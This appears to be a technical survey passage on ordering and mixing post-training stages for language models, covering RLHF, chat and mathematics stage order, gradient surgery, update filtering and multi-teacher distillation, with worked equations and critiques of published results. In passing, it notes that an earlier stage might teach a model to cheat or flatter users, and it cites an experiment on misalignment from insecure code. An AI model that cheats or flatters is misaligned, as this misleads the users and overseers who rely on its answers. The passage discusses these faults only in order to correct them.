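Wang and colleagues had also tried instruction-following before RLHF on one of their models and got much worse results, but the two papers' RLHF stages were very different. The first paper's stage ran for about 800 steps with no KL penalty and used a reward model that returned a single score. The second paper's ran for about 30 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.03 and used a much larger model that reasoned about pairs of responses before scoring them. The starting models differed too. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on how each model behaves and learns.

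Both choices are consistent with the rule that the stage that does less harm to the other should go last. In the first pipeline, RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, while instruction-following training with the combined reward lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.6 points. In the second, RLHF did less harm. The harm depends on the particular version of a stage, so a designer who lengthens RLHF or changes its reward model has to measure it again. It also depends on the response mode. When Yang and colleagues ran RLHF both with and without written reasoning, instruction-following dropped so far that they couldn't fully recover it, and they kept only the version with reasoning.

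The KL penalty probably explains less of the improvement than its setting suggests. Yang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.03 for RLHF to preserve abilities in other domains, and to 0 in the instruction-following, multi-domain and long-context stages. (The paper's general description says that training removed the KL term entirely, which can't apply to RLHF.) With GRPO's rescaled rewards, the rewards for two responses can easily differ by 1. At a stage's theoretical optimum, that difference would multiply the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about e^33, or several hundred trillion. A penalty that weak would hardly restrain a stage that ran to completion, so stopping after about 30 steps probably did more to protect earlier training. No experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of stopping early.

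### Chat and mathematics in either order

Researchers at Baidu and the University of Alberta changed only the order of the chat and mathematics stages and reported the resulting scores, which neither NVIDIA paper does. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 8,500 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and about 7,500 real chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the replies. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference and normally made two passes (epochs) through its data.

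| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat for four epochs, then mathematics for two | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat for four epochs, then mathematics for four | 60.0 | 40.3 |

Each score is the average of three benchmarks. One of the chat benchmarks runs from −100 to 100, so a chat average can be negative.

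Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points, while training on chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3. Cai and colleagues also tested for rigidity, where the first stage limits what the model can learn in the next. The chat score was 9.6 points lower when chat followed mathematics than with chat-only training, and the mathematics score was 0.9 points lower when mathematics followed chat than with mathematics-only training. The paper's text gives the mathematics gap as 1.3, but its scores of 61.3 and 60.4 differ by 0.9. The researchers conclude that chat suffers more from forgetting, that rigidity is worse when mathematics comes first, and that chat should usually come first.

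These comparisons count a point of chat as equal to a point of mathematics, although the chat scores vary far more. The two single-domain models differ by 44.6 points on chat and 6.5 on mathematics. As percentages of those differences, the losses in the later stage were 15% for chat and 20% for mathematics, so forgetting was slightly worse for mathematics. The rigidity gaps, 9.6 points for chat and 0.9 for mathematics, become 22% and 14%. This still favours putting chat first, but by much less than the gaps in points do.

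The chat-first order's lead also depends on one benchmark, AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The chat-first order scored 46.8 on it, while the mathematics-first order scored 35.4. The two orders scored almost the same on a second chat benchmark, and mathematics first was 3.8 points ahead on creative writing.

The last two rows of the table are more useful to a designer than the comparison of stage orders. A longer chat stage followed by the normal mathematics stage nearly matched both single-domain models, though it needed 50% more training than the basic sequence. Doubling the mathematics stage as well lowered the chat score by 6.9 points and the mathematics score by 1.6. Once the later stage has reached the single-domain score, more training can lower both scores, so it makes sense to test both the earlier and current goals when deciding when to stop.

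A third stage can make order matter much more. When Cai and colleagues added a final stage of training on checkable instructions, the model scored 59.9 on mathematics if it had learned chat first, but only 0.9 if it had learned mathematics first. The lower-scoring model may have stopped writing its answers in the expected format, since it seems unlikely that one extra stage erased nearly all of its mathematics. In an earlier trial, mathematics scores fell sharply during chat training unless the mathematics reward had also required the model to put its reasoning and response between markers in the right order. A designer who sees such a collapse should read some answers before concluding that the model has lost the skill.

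### The role of entropy

Cai and colleagues explain rigidity by entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. For one token, it is

−Σ p log p

summed over every possible next token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.056. The difference matters because GRPO learns by comparing sampled responses. Eight rollouts would include a token with a probability of 50% at least once 99.6% of the time, but a token with a probability of 1% only 8% of the time. A policy with very low entropy gives the evaluator few alternatives to reward.

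In the Qwen experiments, entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. The fall may occur because a verifier that accepts only one answer encourages the model to settle on whatever reliably produces it. As a result of these changes, the model trained on mathematics first began the chat stage with less varied responses than a model trained only on chat, while the model trained on chat first began mathematics with more varied ones. Cai and colleagues advise training early on domains that preserve high entropy.

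This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't change entropy independently of the order, so the change in entropy could accompany rigidity without causing it. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B don't fit the explanation well. The Llama model trained only on chat scored 29.2 on chat, and the one trained on mathematics first scored 31.0, so the mathematics stage doesn't seem to have limited later learning. When mathematics came second, the chat score fell to −0.1.

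Training settings also affect entropy. Wang and colleagues found that instruction-following training lowered entropy, and that mathematics and code training restored it when they sampled at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. Mathematics training therefore doesn't always narrow a policy. If the second stage learns slowly, a designer can measure entropy on that stage's prompts and try a higher temperature before reordering the stages.

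### Mixing the prompts

Training on every domain at once removes the question of order. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), using a single reinforcement-learning stage for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Its report says this approach balances performance across domains and avoids the forgetting that often comes with several stages. The claim about forgetting makes sense, because a mixed stage keeps rewarding each domain throughout training. Still, DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage with distillation from specialist models in its next model, DeepSeek-V4.

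Training in a single stage doesn't prevent the domains from interfering with one another. Cai and colleagues put equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts in each batch and trained for as many total steps as in the two-stage runs. The table compares this single-stage run with both orders of the two-stage runs, and with two methods for resolving conflicts (see the section on gradient surgery below). "All" is the average of 11 benchmarks, including some for instruction-following and general knowledge that the training didn't target.

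| Training | Qwen: mathematics | Qwen: chat | Qwen: all | Llama: mathematics | Llama: chat | Llama: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Mixed, global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Mixed, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

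The better order for Qwen was the worse one for Llama, which supports NVIDIA's view that no order suits every model. On overall average, plain mixing scored 1.6 points below the better order for Qwen and 2.0 below it for Llama, while the worse order scored 2.3 and 6.4 points below. Mixing therefore looks like a reasonable hedge for a designer who can't test both orders.

Changing the proportions didn't remove the interference. Cai and colleagues also tried mixtures with 10% and 90% mathematics. Mathematics scores rose with the share of mathematics prompts, but even the 90% mixture scored lower than training on mathematics alone. The effect on chat was less regular.

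To find out why, the researchers compared the gradients from the two kinds of prompt during training. The gradients often conflicted, and one was sometimes much larger than the other. When developers add these gradients, the larger one can dominate the update even if the batch contains equal numbers of each kind of prompt, so the proportion of prompts doesn't determine how much weight each domain gets.

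### When a weighted sum harms one of its goals

"Training on all rewards at once" can also mean scoring each response for several goals and adding the scores. This creates a different problem, because the rewards conflict on the same responses. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a test for when performance on one goal will get worse.

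Let s be the combined score, r_m the reward for goal m, and η a small step size, which plays the part of 1/β in the formula for a stage's optimum. A step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηs) and rescales. For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, so the new probability of response y is approximately

π(y)[1 + η(s(y) − average s)]

Multiplying by r_m(y) and summing over all responses gives the change in the goal's average reward:

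η Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance is positive if responses with a higher combined score also tend to do better on goal m. This is the same relationship that governs the growth of an unwanted habit, with a reward in place of the habit. If s is a weighted sum with weights λ_j, the covariance splits into

Σ λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

One term in this sum, the goal's own weight times its variance, is never negative. The goal gets worse when negative covariances with other goals outweigh that term.

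Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem with a long reply half the time and a short one otherwise. Long replies are correct 90% of the time and short ones 60%. A correct reply earns an accuracy reward of 1, and a short reply earns a conciseness reward of 1. The variance of the accuracy reward is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its covariance with the conciseness reward is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.075. If the combined score gives accuracy a weight of 1 and conciseness a weight of 2, its covariance with accuracy is 0.1875 − 2 × 0.075 = 0.0375, so training on it improves accuracy.

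Suppose the model has improved, and long replies are now always correct and short ones are correct 80% of the time. The variance of accuracy has fallen to 0.09, and its covariance with conciseness is −0.05. With the same weights, the result is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01, so further training makes the model less accurate. Weights that worked at the start of a stage can therefore reduce accuracy later, even if the rewards and the designer's priorities stay the same. The designer can detect this by regularly computing the covariances from the current rollouts, which takes very little extra compute.

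Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of combining rewards or their gradients when training for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, eight of them improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum had this effect on accuracy. Lu and Jiang suggest that the choice of model matters because training can stall near a solution that favours the easy goals, for example when the model gives little probability to the best response.

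They also built a controller called COVER, which raises a goal's weight when a covariance of this kind falls below a target. On MATH-500, accuracy fell 14.9 percentage points from its peak by the end of training with a plain weighted sum, and 10.1 points with COVER. COVER raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%. The gain is useful, but accuracy still fell a long way from its peak, so a designer using COVER needs to save and test checkpoints.

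Like the formula it comes from, the law applies to each prompt separately, so it can't explain the interference that Cai and colleagues measured between chat and mathematics prompts. That interference must come mainly from shared parameters, and a designer has to look at gradients to understand it.

### Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery changes the gradients before adding them. The version that Cai and colleagues build on is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then makes the other goal worse. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

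g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁

The update is g₁′ + g₂′. If the dot product isn't negative, both gradients stay as they are.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a mathematics gradient of (3, 0) and a chat gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3, so they conflict. Adding them gives the update (2, 1). For a small step, the change in each goal is proportional to the dot product of its gradient with the update. These dot products are 6 for mathematics and −1 for chat, so the step improves mathematics but makes chat worse.

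Surgery changes the mathematics gradient to

(3, 0) − (−3/2)(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

and the chat gradient to

(−1, 1) − (−3/9)(3, 0) = (0, 1)

The new update is (1.5, 2.5), which gives a change of 4.5 for mathematics and 1 for chat. Mathematics improves more slowly than before, but chat now improves too. With two goals, surgery never harms either one if the step is small enough. But if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the update is zero and training stops. The method provides no way to choose between the goals when no direction helps both.

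Cai and colleagues apply the formula separately to each module, such as the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. Suppose the dot product is −3 in one module and +1 in another. "Global" surgery uses the total, −2, so it alters both modules, including the one without a conflict. If the dot products are −1 and +2, the total is positive, and global surgery leaves the conflict in the first module unresolved. Modular surgery avoids both errors by altering only the modules with a negative dot product. It took about 163 seconds in a training run of roughly 30 hours, but it needs memory for a separate gradient from each domain.

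Compared with plain mixing, modular surgery raised the overall average by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen. These gains are substantial but come from only part of the test suite. On Qwen, a rise in AlpacaEval from 26.2 to 59.3 accounts for 3.0 of the 4.5 points, while the general-knowledge average fell by 1.2. On Llama, mathematics fell by 0.6. Global surgery, the older method, achieved most of the improvement on its own, gaining 4.2 points on Llama and 3.8 on Qwen.

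A further experiment makes the size of the Qwen gain uncertain. With instruction-following prompts added to the mixture as a third domain, modular surgery beat plain mixing by 5.3 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Qwen. Qwen's chat score under plain mixing was 49.3 with these prompts, up from 38.0 without them, so modular surgery had much less room to improve it. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether the new prompts helped chat or the original mixed run was unusually poor.

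Gradient surgery also depends on conflicts showing up in the gradients. Lu and Jiang found that goals could suffer even when standard gradient measures showed no strong conflict. Similarly, Bhandari and colleagues' study of sequential DPO found nearly perpendicular gradients in stages that did clear damage. Designers therefore still need to test performance on each goal, even when the rate of gradient conflict is low.

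### Filtering the updates of later stages

Gradient surgery needs data from both domains in each batch, which training on one domain at a time doesn't provide. Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, use the parameters as a record of earlier training. After each stage, they subtract the old parameters from the new ones, layer by layer. They apply singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ordered by size, to each difference and keep enough of the largest directions to account for 95% of the squared change.

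In later stages, the method multiplies the part of each proposed update that moves along an earlier direction by 1.2 and the part that moves against one by 0.2. It leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. For example, if the earlier stage moved the parameters along (1, 0), a proposed update of (−0.5, 0.8) becomes (−0.1, 0.8), and one of (0.5, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8).

CARE-RL combines this filter with a new reward model for open-ended tasks, which scores each response either as a whole or against a list of criteria, depending on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following, then chat, then mathematics. Ordinary sequential training averaged 48.3 across eight benchmarks. The filter alone raised this to 49.5, the reward model alone to 49.4, and both together to 50.7. The strongest competing method, the kind of distillation that NVIDIA uses, reached 49.8. CARE-RL's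 lead of 0.9 points depends on the new reward model, because the filter alone scored 0.3 points below distillation.

The filter did reduce forgetting. Variants with different settings show what each part contributes. "Loss" is the average drop on domains from earlier stages.

| Setting | Along earlier directions | Against earlier directions | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence | × 1 | × 1 | 48.3 | 1.5 |
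| Perpendicular movement only | × 0 | × 0 | 48.7 | 0.4 |
| No suppression | × 1.2 | × 1 | 49.8 | 2.1 |
| No amplification | × 1 | × 0.2 | 49.5 | 0.9 |
| Full method | × 1.2 | × 0.2 | 50.7 | 0.7 |

Of the four filters, the one that blocked all movement along or against earlier directions protected earlier domains best but gave the lowest average. Some of what a later stage needs to learn seems to lie in the same directions as earlier training, so the setting with the least forgetting isn't necessarily the best. The first row also lacks the new reward model that the full method uses, so it is an imperfect baseline.

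The paper also reports a lead of 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B, but its baseline figures there are hard to trust. For the model trained on chat before mathematics, it gives chat scores of 35.7 on one benchmark, 35.4 on creative writing and 43.9 on a test of research questions. Cai and colleagues had published the same three numbers for the opposite order, but with 35.4 as the score on AlpacaEval and 43.9 as the score on creative writing. Two independent experiments are very unlikely to produce that match. The Qwen3-4B results don't have this problem, though they come from one small model, one order of stages and training that changed only a small set of added parameters.

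The filter also treats everything an earlier stage changed as worth keeping. If that stage taught the model to cheat or flatter users, the filter would protect the fault along with the skill, and would weaken by 80% any part of a corrective stage that opposed the fault. A designer who runs a later stage to undo something should switch the filter off or leave the faulty stage out of the filter's record.

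### When to use a sequence and when to mix

The choice should depend mainly on whether the rewards apply to the same prompts. If users expect one reply to satisfy two goals, such as obeying a word limit and reading well, a single stage that scores both is usually safer. Separate stages would each reward some replies that fail the other's test, as NVIDIA's instruction-following and RLHF stages did. If one goal is a strict requirement, the designer can give the other reward only to replies that meet it, as Wang and colleagues did. If some of one goal can be traded for more of the other, a weighted sum of the rewards is more suitable, but the weights may need to change during training.

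Developers have more choice about the order of training when rewards apply to different prompts. Training in sequence has a clear advantage when the domains need very different amounts of computation. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the programming stage allowed responses of up to 118,000 tokens, and checking one batch took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. RLHF allowed 16,000 tokens, so putting both in one batch would leave much of the hardware idle. Yang and colleagues did combine science questions, tool use and structured output, because these had similar response lengths and checking times and the mixture didn't lower any benchmark scores. They kept long-context training separate after finding that including other domains in that stage lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks.

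A sequence also suits domains where one stage prepares the model for the next. In the first NVIDIA pipeline, RLHF helped with both mathematics and code by making responses shorter. A sequence is also suitable when one stage harms another much more than the reverse, because the stage that does the least harm can go last, with a limit on how long it runs. Training meant to repair earlier damage also belongs in a later stage. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary chat data removed far more misalignment when the model trained on it after the insecure code than when the two were mixed.

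Mixing is more attractive when each domain seriously harms the other, because then no order can protect both. In that case, gradient surgery is worth trying if the developers have enough memory for it. Mixing also makes sense when they expect to add or replace domains often, since each change could alter the best order.

A partial mixture is often enough. The designer can train the expensive domains in sequence and give each later stage a small share of prompts for the behaviours most at risk. For example, an ordinary mathematics stage has no evaluator for behaviours such as abstention or refusal, but it can include some prompts that reward them, like the unanswerable problems in the hallucination-tax experiments.

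For two domains, five short runs from the same checkpoint can settle much of the choice: one on each domain alone, one in each order, and one on a mixture. The two-stage and mixed runs should give each domain the same number of updates as its single-domain run. The single-domain runs show how much each domain can gain, so the designer can express every loss as a share of that gain instead of comparing raw points from different benchmarks. Five domains have 120 possible orders, which is too many to test, but only ten pairs. It is more realistic to test the pairs most likely to conflict, and then the full pipeline at small scale. The choice should still be checked at the final model size, because the ranking of the two orders reversed between Qwen and Llama models of almost the same size.

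## Teachers that conflict with rewards and teachers that repair earlier stages

A designer can train the policy to imitate a teacher, through SFT or on-policy distillation, rather than have it learn every goal from rewards. Imitation can conflict with a reward, because the response most like the teacher's isn't always the one that gets the highest reward. But a teacher can also restore a skill that an earlier training stage damaged.

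### Imitation against reward

In January 2026, Niu and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning after SFT raises the SFT loss. This loss is the average of −log π(y) over the example responses, so it is low when the policy gives the examples a high probability. The proof assumes that SFT has fitted the distribution of examples, p, exactly. Reinforcement learning then reaches its KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales by Z. For each prompt, the loss rises by

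log Z − (average r)/β

where the average is over the examples. Jensen's inequality guarantees that this is never negative.

The same quantity is easier to interpret in another form. The rise is the average of log p(y) − log π(y) over the examples, which is the KL divergence from the example distribution to the new policy:

Σ p(y) log[p(y)/π(y)]

Once a model fits its SFT examples perfectly, any change to its output distribution raises the SFT loss, even one that corrects mistakes in the examples. This is true whether or not reinforcement learning causes the change. Suppose 80% of the examples for a prompt give the right answer and 20% give a wrong one, and reinforcement learning raises the model's share of right answers from 80% to 99%. The SFT loss rises from 0.50 to 0.93, although the model now makes a twentieth as many errors. A designer who sees the SFT loss rise therefore still has to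 test the behaviour that the examples were meant to teach.

Niu and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen3-0.6B with CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. They trained the model for two epochs of SFT and then used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right label and −1 for a wrong one. The SFT loss jumped when GRPO began and eventually exceeded the untrained model's loss. The wording of the answers is a likely cause. The reward required a strict format that the SFT model didn't always use, and learning that format could raise the loss even if every label stayed the same. A conflict over the labels can't explain the rise, because both stages trained the model towards the same ones.

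The paper also proves the reverse result, that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. The proof assumes that SFT changes the policy by at least some minimum amount, and that any departure from the reinforcement-learning policy lowers the average reward in proportion to the KL divergence. These assumptions imply the conclusion almost immediately, but the second is hard to satisfy. With a KL penalty, training stops short of the highest possible reward, so some nearby policies have a higher average reward. Without a penalty, a policy can move probability between two top-scoring responses without lowering its average reward. SFT on good examples could therefore leave the reward unchanged or even raise it.

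A weaker result in the same paper is more useful because it doesn't need that assumption. If rewards lie between −R and R, and SFT moves the policy by an average KL divergence of B, the average reward can change by at most R√(2B). If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, a divergence of 0.02 can change the average reward by at most 0.2, which is ten percentage points of accuracy.

When the researchers ran SFT after GRPO, the reward fell sharply. The final model labelled about 67.2% of sentences correctly, compared with 69.5% for the untrained model. This test accepted a label anywhere in the response, so formatting errors explain less of the drop. Since the SFT examples contained the right labels, the result looks more like forgetting than a conflict between evaluators. It also comes from one very small model on one task.

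### Blending examples and rewards

Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and reinforcement learning as a single optimisation problem. Several methods already combine the two. LUFFY adds solutions written by a stronger model to the rollouts that GRPO compares, ReLIFT alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning, and SRFT uses both losses in every batch. Their developers reported better results than they got from SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

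Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to faulty baselines. Training software often splits a large batch into smaller ones and adds up their gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the gradient of the first small batch when the optimiser ran on the CPU. Another bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, averaged the loss within each small batch before averaging across them, so a token counted for more if its batch contained few tokens. Fixing both bugs raised the SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0 on a set of six benchmarks, and most of the gain came from the DeepSpeed fix. SRFT's baseline instead suffered from a poorly chosen learning rate.

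The table compares the corrected baselines with the best blended method for each model. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best blended method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

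The 50-step version also needed 45% less computation than LUFFY. The blended methods did particularly badly on Llama because it could solve few problems at the start, so there was little for reinforcement learning to reward. After SFT, the model earned about 60% of the available reward from the first step. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored 62.5 and the sequence scored 59.9. Limozin and colleagues add that blending might still help a model that has already had a sound SFT stage, a combination none of these methods' developers had reported trying.

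The examples and the reward in this experiment reflected the same standard for a good answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples, and the dataset's creators removed those that failed Math-Verify, the program that later supplied the reward. The experiment therefore supports training in sequence when the two evaluators agree, but it provides no evidence about examples that teach something the reward penalises, such as abstaining.

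Moving away from the SFT examples can be an improvement. During reinforcement learning, Qwen's responses shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 as its accuracy rose. It had moved away from the long-winded examples, a change that would normally raise the SFT loss and so look like damage.

### Combining several teachers

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, often shortened to MOPD, the advantage of each token is

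log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Training makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The average advantage over the tokens the student might write at that point equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it reaches zero when the two match.

Teachers can still disagree. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.3, one teacher gives it 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. The advantages are log(0.6/0.3) = +0.69 and log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10, with a mean of −0.20. Training on the mean would make the token slightly less likely, although one teacher gives it twice the student's probability. If the designer instead averaged the teachers' probabilities first, the average would be 0.35 and the advantage +0.15, so the token would become more likely. Averaging logarithms means that a very low probability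 from one teacher can outweigh the other teacher almost entirely. If the second teacher's probability were 0.001, the mean advantage would be −2.5.

Most developers avoid the problem by assigning one teacher to each prompt. A mathematics prompt goes to the mathematics teacher, and the other teachers have no effect on that update. This works well for prompts that clearly belong to one domain, but a request to explain a proof kindly in under 100 words could go to a mathematics, chat or instruction-following teacher. If the designer always sends such prompts to the mathematics teacher, the student isn't directly trained to be kind or meet the length limit when answering them. If similar prompts go to different teachers at random, the teachers' advantages average out over training and the original conflict returns.

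According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), most implementations still choose the teacher from the prompt's domain label. One exception is H-OPD, which uses confidence to choose between a teacher that handles images and a text-only teacher at each token. This lets both contribute to one response, but confidence is a poor way to settle a difference in values, because a teacher trained to guess may be very confident.

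In a controlled experiment, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that even true domain labels were far from enough to give each domain a fair share of the training. When the loss is an average over all tokens, domains with longer responses get more weight per prompt. With equal numbers of prompts, a domain whose responses average 5,500 tokens gets five times the weight of one whose responses average 1,100. Averaging within each response and then within each domain avoids this. The averaging that Limozin and colleagues treated as a bug can therefore be the right choice when a designer wants every teacher to count equally.

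### Recovering lost skills in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues used distillation partway through training because earlier stages had lowered some benchmark scores. They chose three teachers from their own checkpoints. The mathematics teacher was the original SFT model, since some later reinforcement learning had shortened the model's reasoning and could harm its mathematics. The chat teacher had gone through RLHF directly after SFT. The third teacher came from the instruction-following and multi-domain stages. All three shared a starting point with the student, so they used the same tokens as the student and assigned them fairly similar probabilities.

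Distillation with only mathematics prompts raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher's score. GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. The gains on ArenaHard were larger.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

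Distillation did better than RLHF on hard prompts with a third as many steps, and matched it on creative writing. Each step probably took less compute, because distillation used 512 responses per update and the pipeline's RLHF stage used 2,048. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the chat teacher, which had already learned through RLHF what the student copied. Distillation quickly transfers a preference from one model to another, but the first model still needs a reward to learn it.

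Yang and colleagues still needed preference training after distillation, so they ran RLHF again, followed by reinforcement learning on long documents, competitive programming and software repair. The finished model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing.

### Comparing distillation with other ways to combine skills

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei et al., 2026) compared distillation with its main alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Every method started from the same SFT checkpoint. The table gives the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model retained.

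| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mixed prompts | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Distillation from three teachers | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

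Distillation has the best average and the most even results, but its lead over mixed prompts is modest in ordinary scores: 0.2 points for mathematics, 1.1 for instruction-following and 1.6 for software. Sequential training was tried in only one order, with mathematics in the middle. Mathematics got worse during the software stage that followed, so a different order might have done better.

Results for Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2-Flash were more mixed. The student matched or slightly beat its teachers on most mathematics and code benchmarks. But on BrowseComp, a test of web research, it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while its best teacher scored 51.7. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best teacher available for that skill was the student itself before distillation, so a stage that imitates teachers can also cause forgetting. These two results conflict with the report's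 claim. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the method as preserving the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model leaves out both BrowseComp and creative writing.

Developers also differ in how much of the teacher they use and whether they keep a reward.

| Model | Teachers | What the student compares | Outcome reward during distillation |
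|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 3 | The token it wrote | No |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | About 6 | The token it wrote | Yes, by default |
| Motif 3 | 7 | The token it wrote | No |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Every token in the vocabulary | No |

The entries for the newer models come from *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 also compares the full vocabulary, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. Comparing only the token that the student generated takes less compute but gives a noisier signal. GLM-5 keeps a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages and, according to *MOPD-Router*, also uses this kind of distillation.

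Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen copy of the student as one of its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this copy as an anchor for prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar outputs. It works much like a KL penalty, but the designer can apply it to chosen prompts.

### When the teachers have moved far apart

The favourable results mostly come from specialists that stayed close to the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested specialists that had moved further away. Each of the six specialists started from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with additional pretraining, then went through large-scale SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Plain distillation recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain. On business tasks that require tools, the student fell from 72.9 to 69.3, although the specialist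 that taught it scored 74.6.

The researchers measured the distance between student and teacher by letting the student write and comparing its 32 most likely next tokens with the teacher's. The initial overlap ranged from 69% for general reasoning to 86% for perception. When the overlap is low, the student gives little probability to the tokens the teacher rates as likely, so it rarely writes them and has trouble learning from the teacher.

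Their solution recovered 91.3% of the gain in its main stage. It begins by averaging the parameters of the student and all six specialists, which raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The table shows the effect of changing one part at a time.

| Change to the method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the student instead of the average | 71.4% |
| Use random prompts | 77.4% |
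| Compare only the token the student wrote | 72.6% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7% |
| Remove the frozen copy of the starting model | 60.8% |

Training on random prompts brought the student closer to its teachers, with a lower loss and higher overlap, but taught it less, so loss and overlap alone are not enough to monitor distillation. The better method uses prompts that the specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't, or, for open-ended tasks, those with the largest difference in score. On random prompts, the specialist and student probably agree most of the time already, so the student can become more like the specialist without learning anything important.

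These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists scored only 3.6 points higher than the student on average, so recovering ten percentage points more of that gain adds less than 0.4 points on the benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks are also internal to the company. In a fully public experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the complete method recovered 97.5% of the gain, compared with 94.1% for the strongest earlier method.

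The complete method includes a short repair stage, which shows how one repair can require another. General reasoning still lagged after the main stage, so Liang and colleagues averaged its specialist into the student again and distilled for ten more updates. This brought general reasoning up to the specialist's level, but domain reasoning fell from 100.2% to 96.6% of its own specialist's score. When they brought back the domain specialist as a teacher, it fell only to 98.9%. They identified this teacher by measuring the overlap again after the averaging. Using a different specialist didn't help.

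Other work confirms that the starting point matters. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that a student's initial benchmark scores don't reliably predict how much it will recover through distillation. In *P²-MOPD* (2026), a parameter merge first gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student 44% of its medical teacher's gain. Ordinary distillation then reduced that share in all three runs, although the student learned well from its other teachers.

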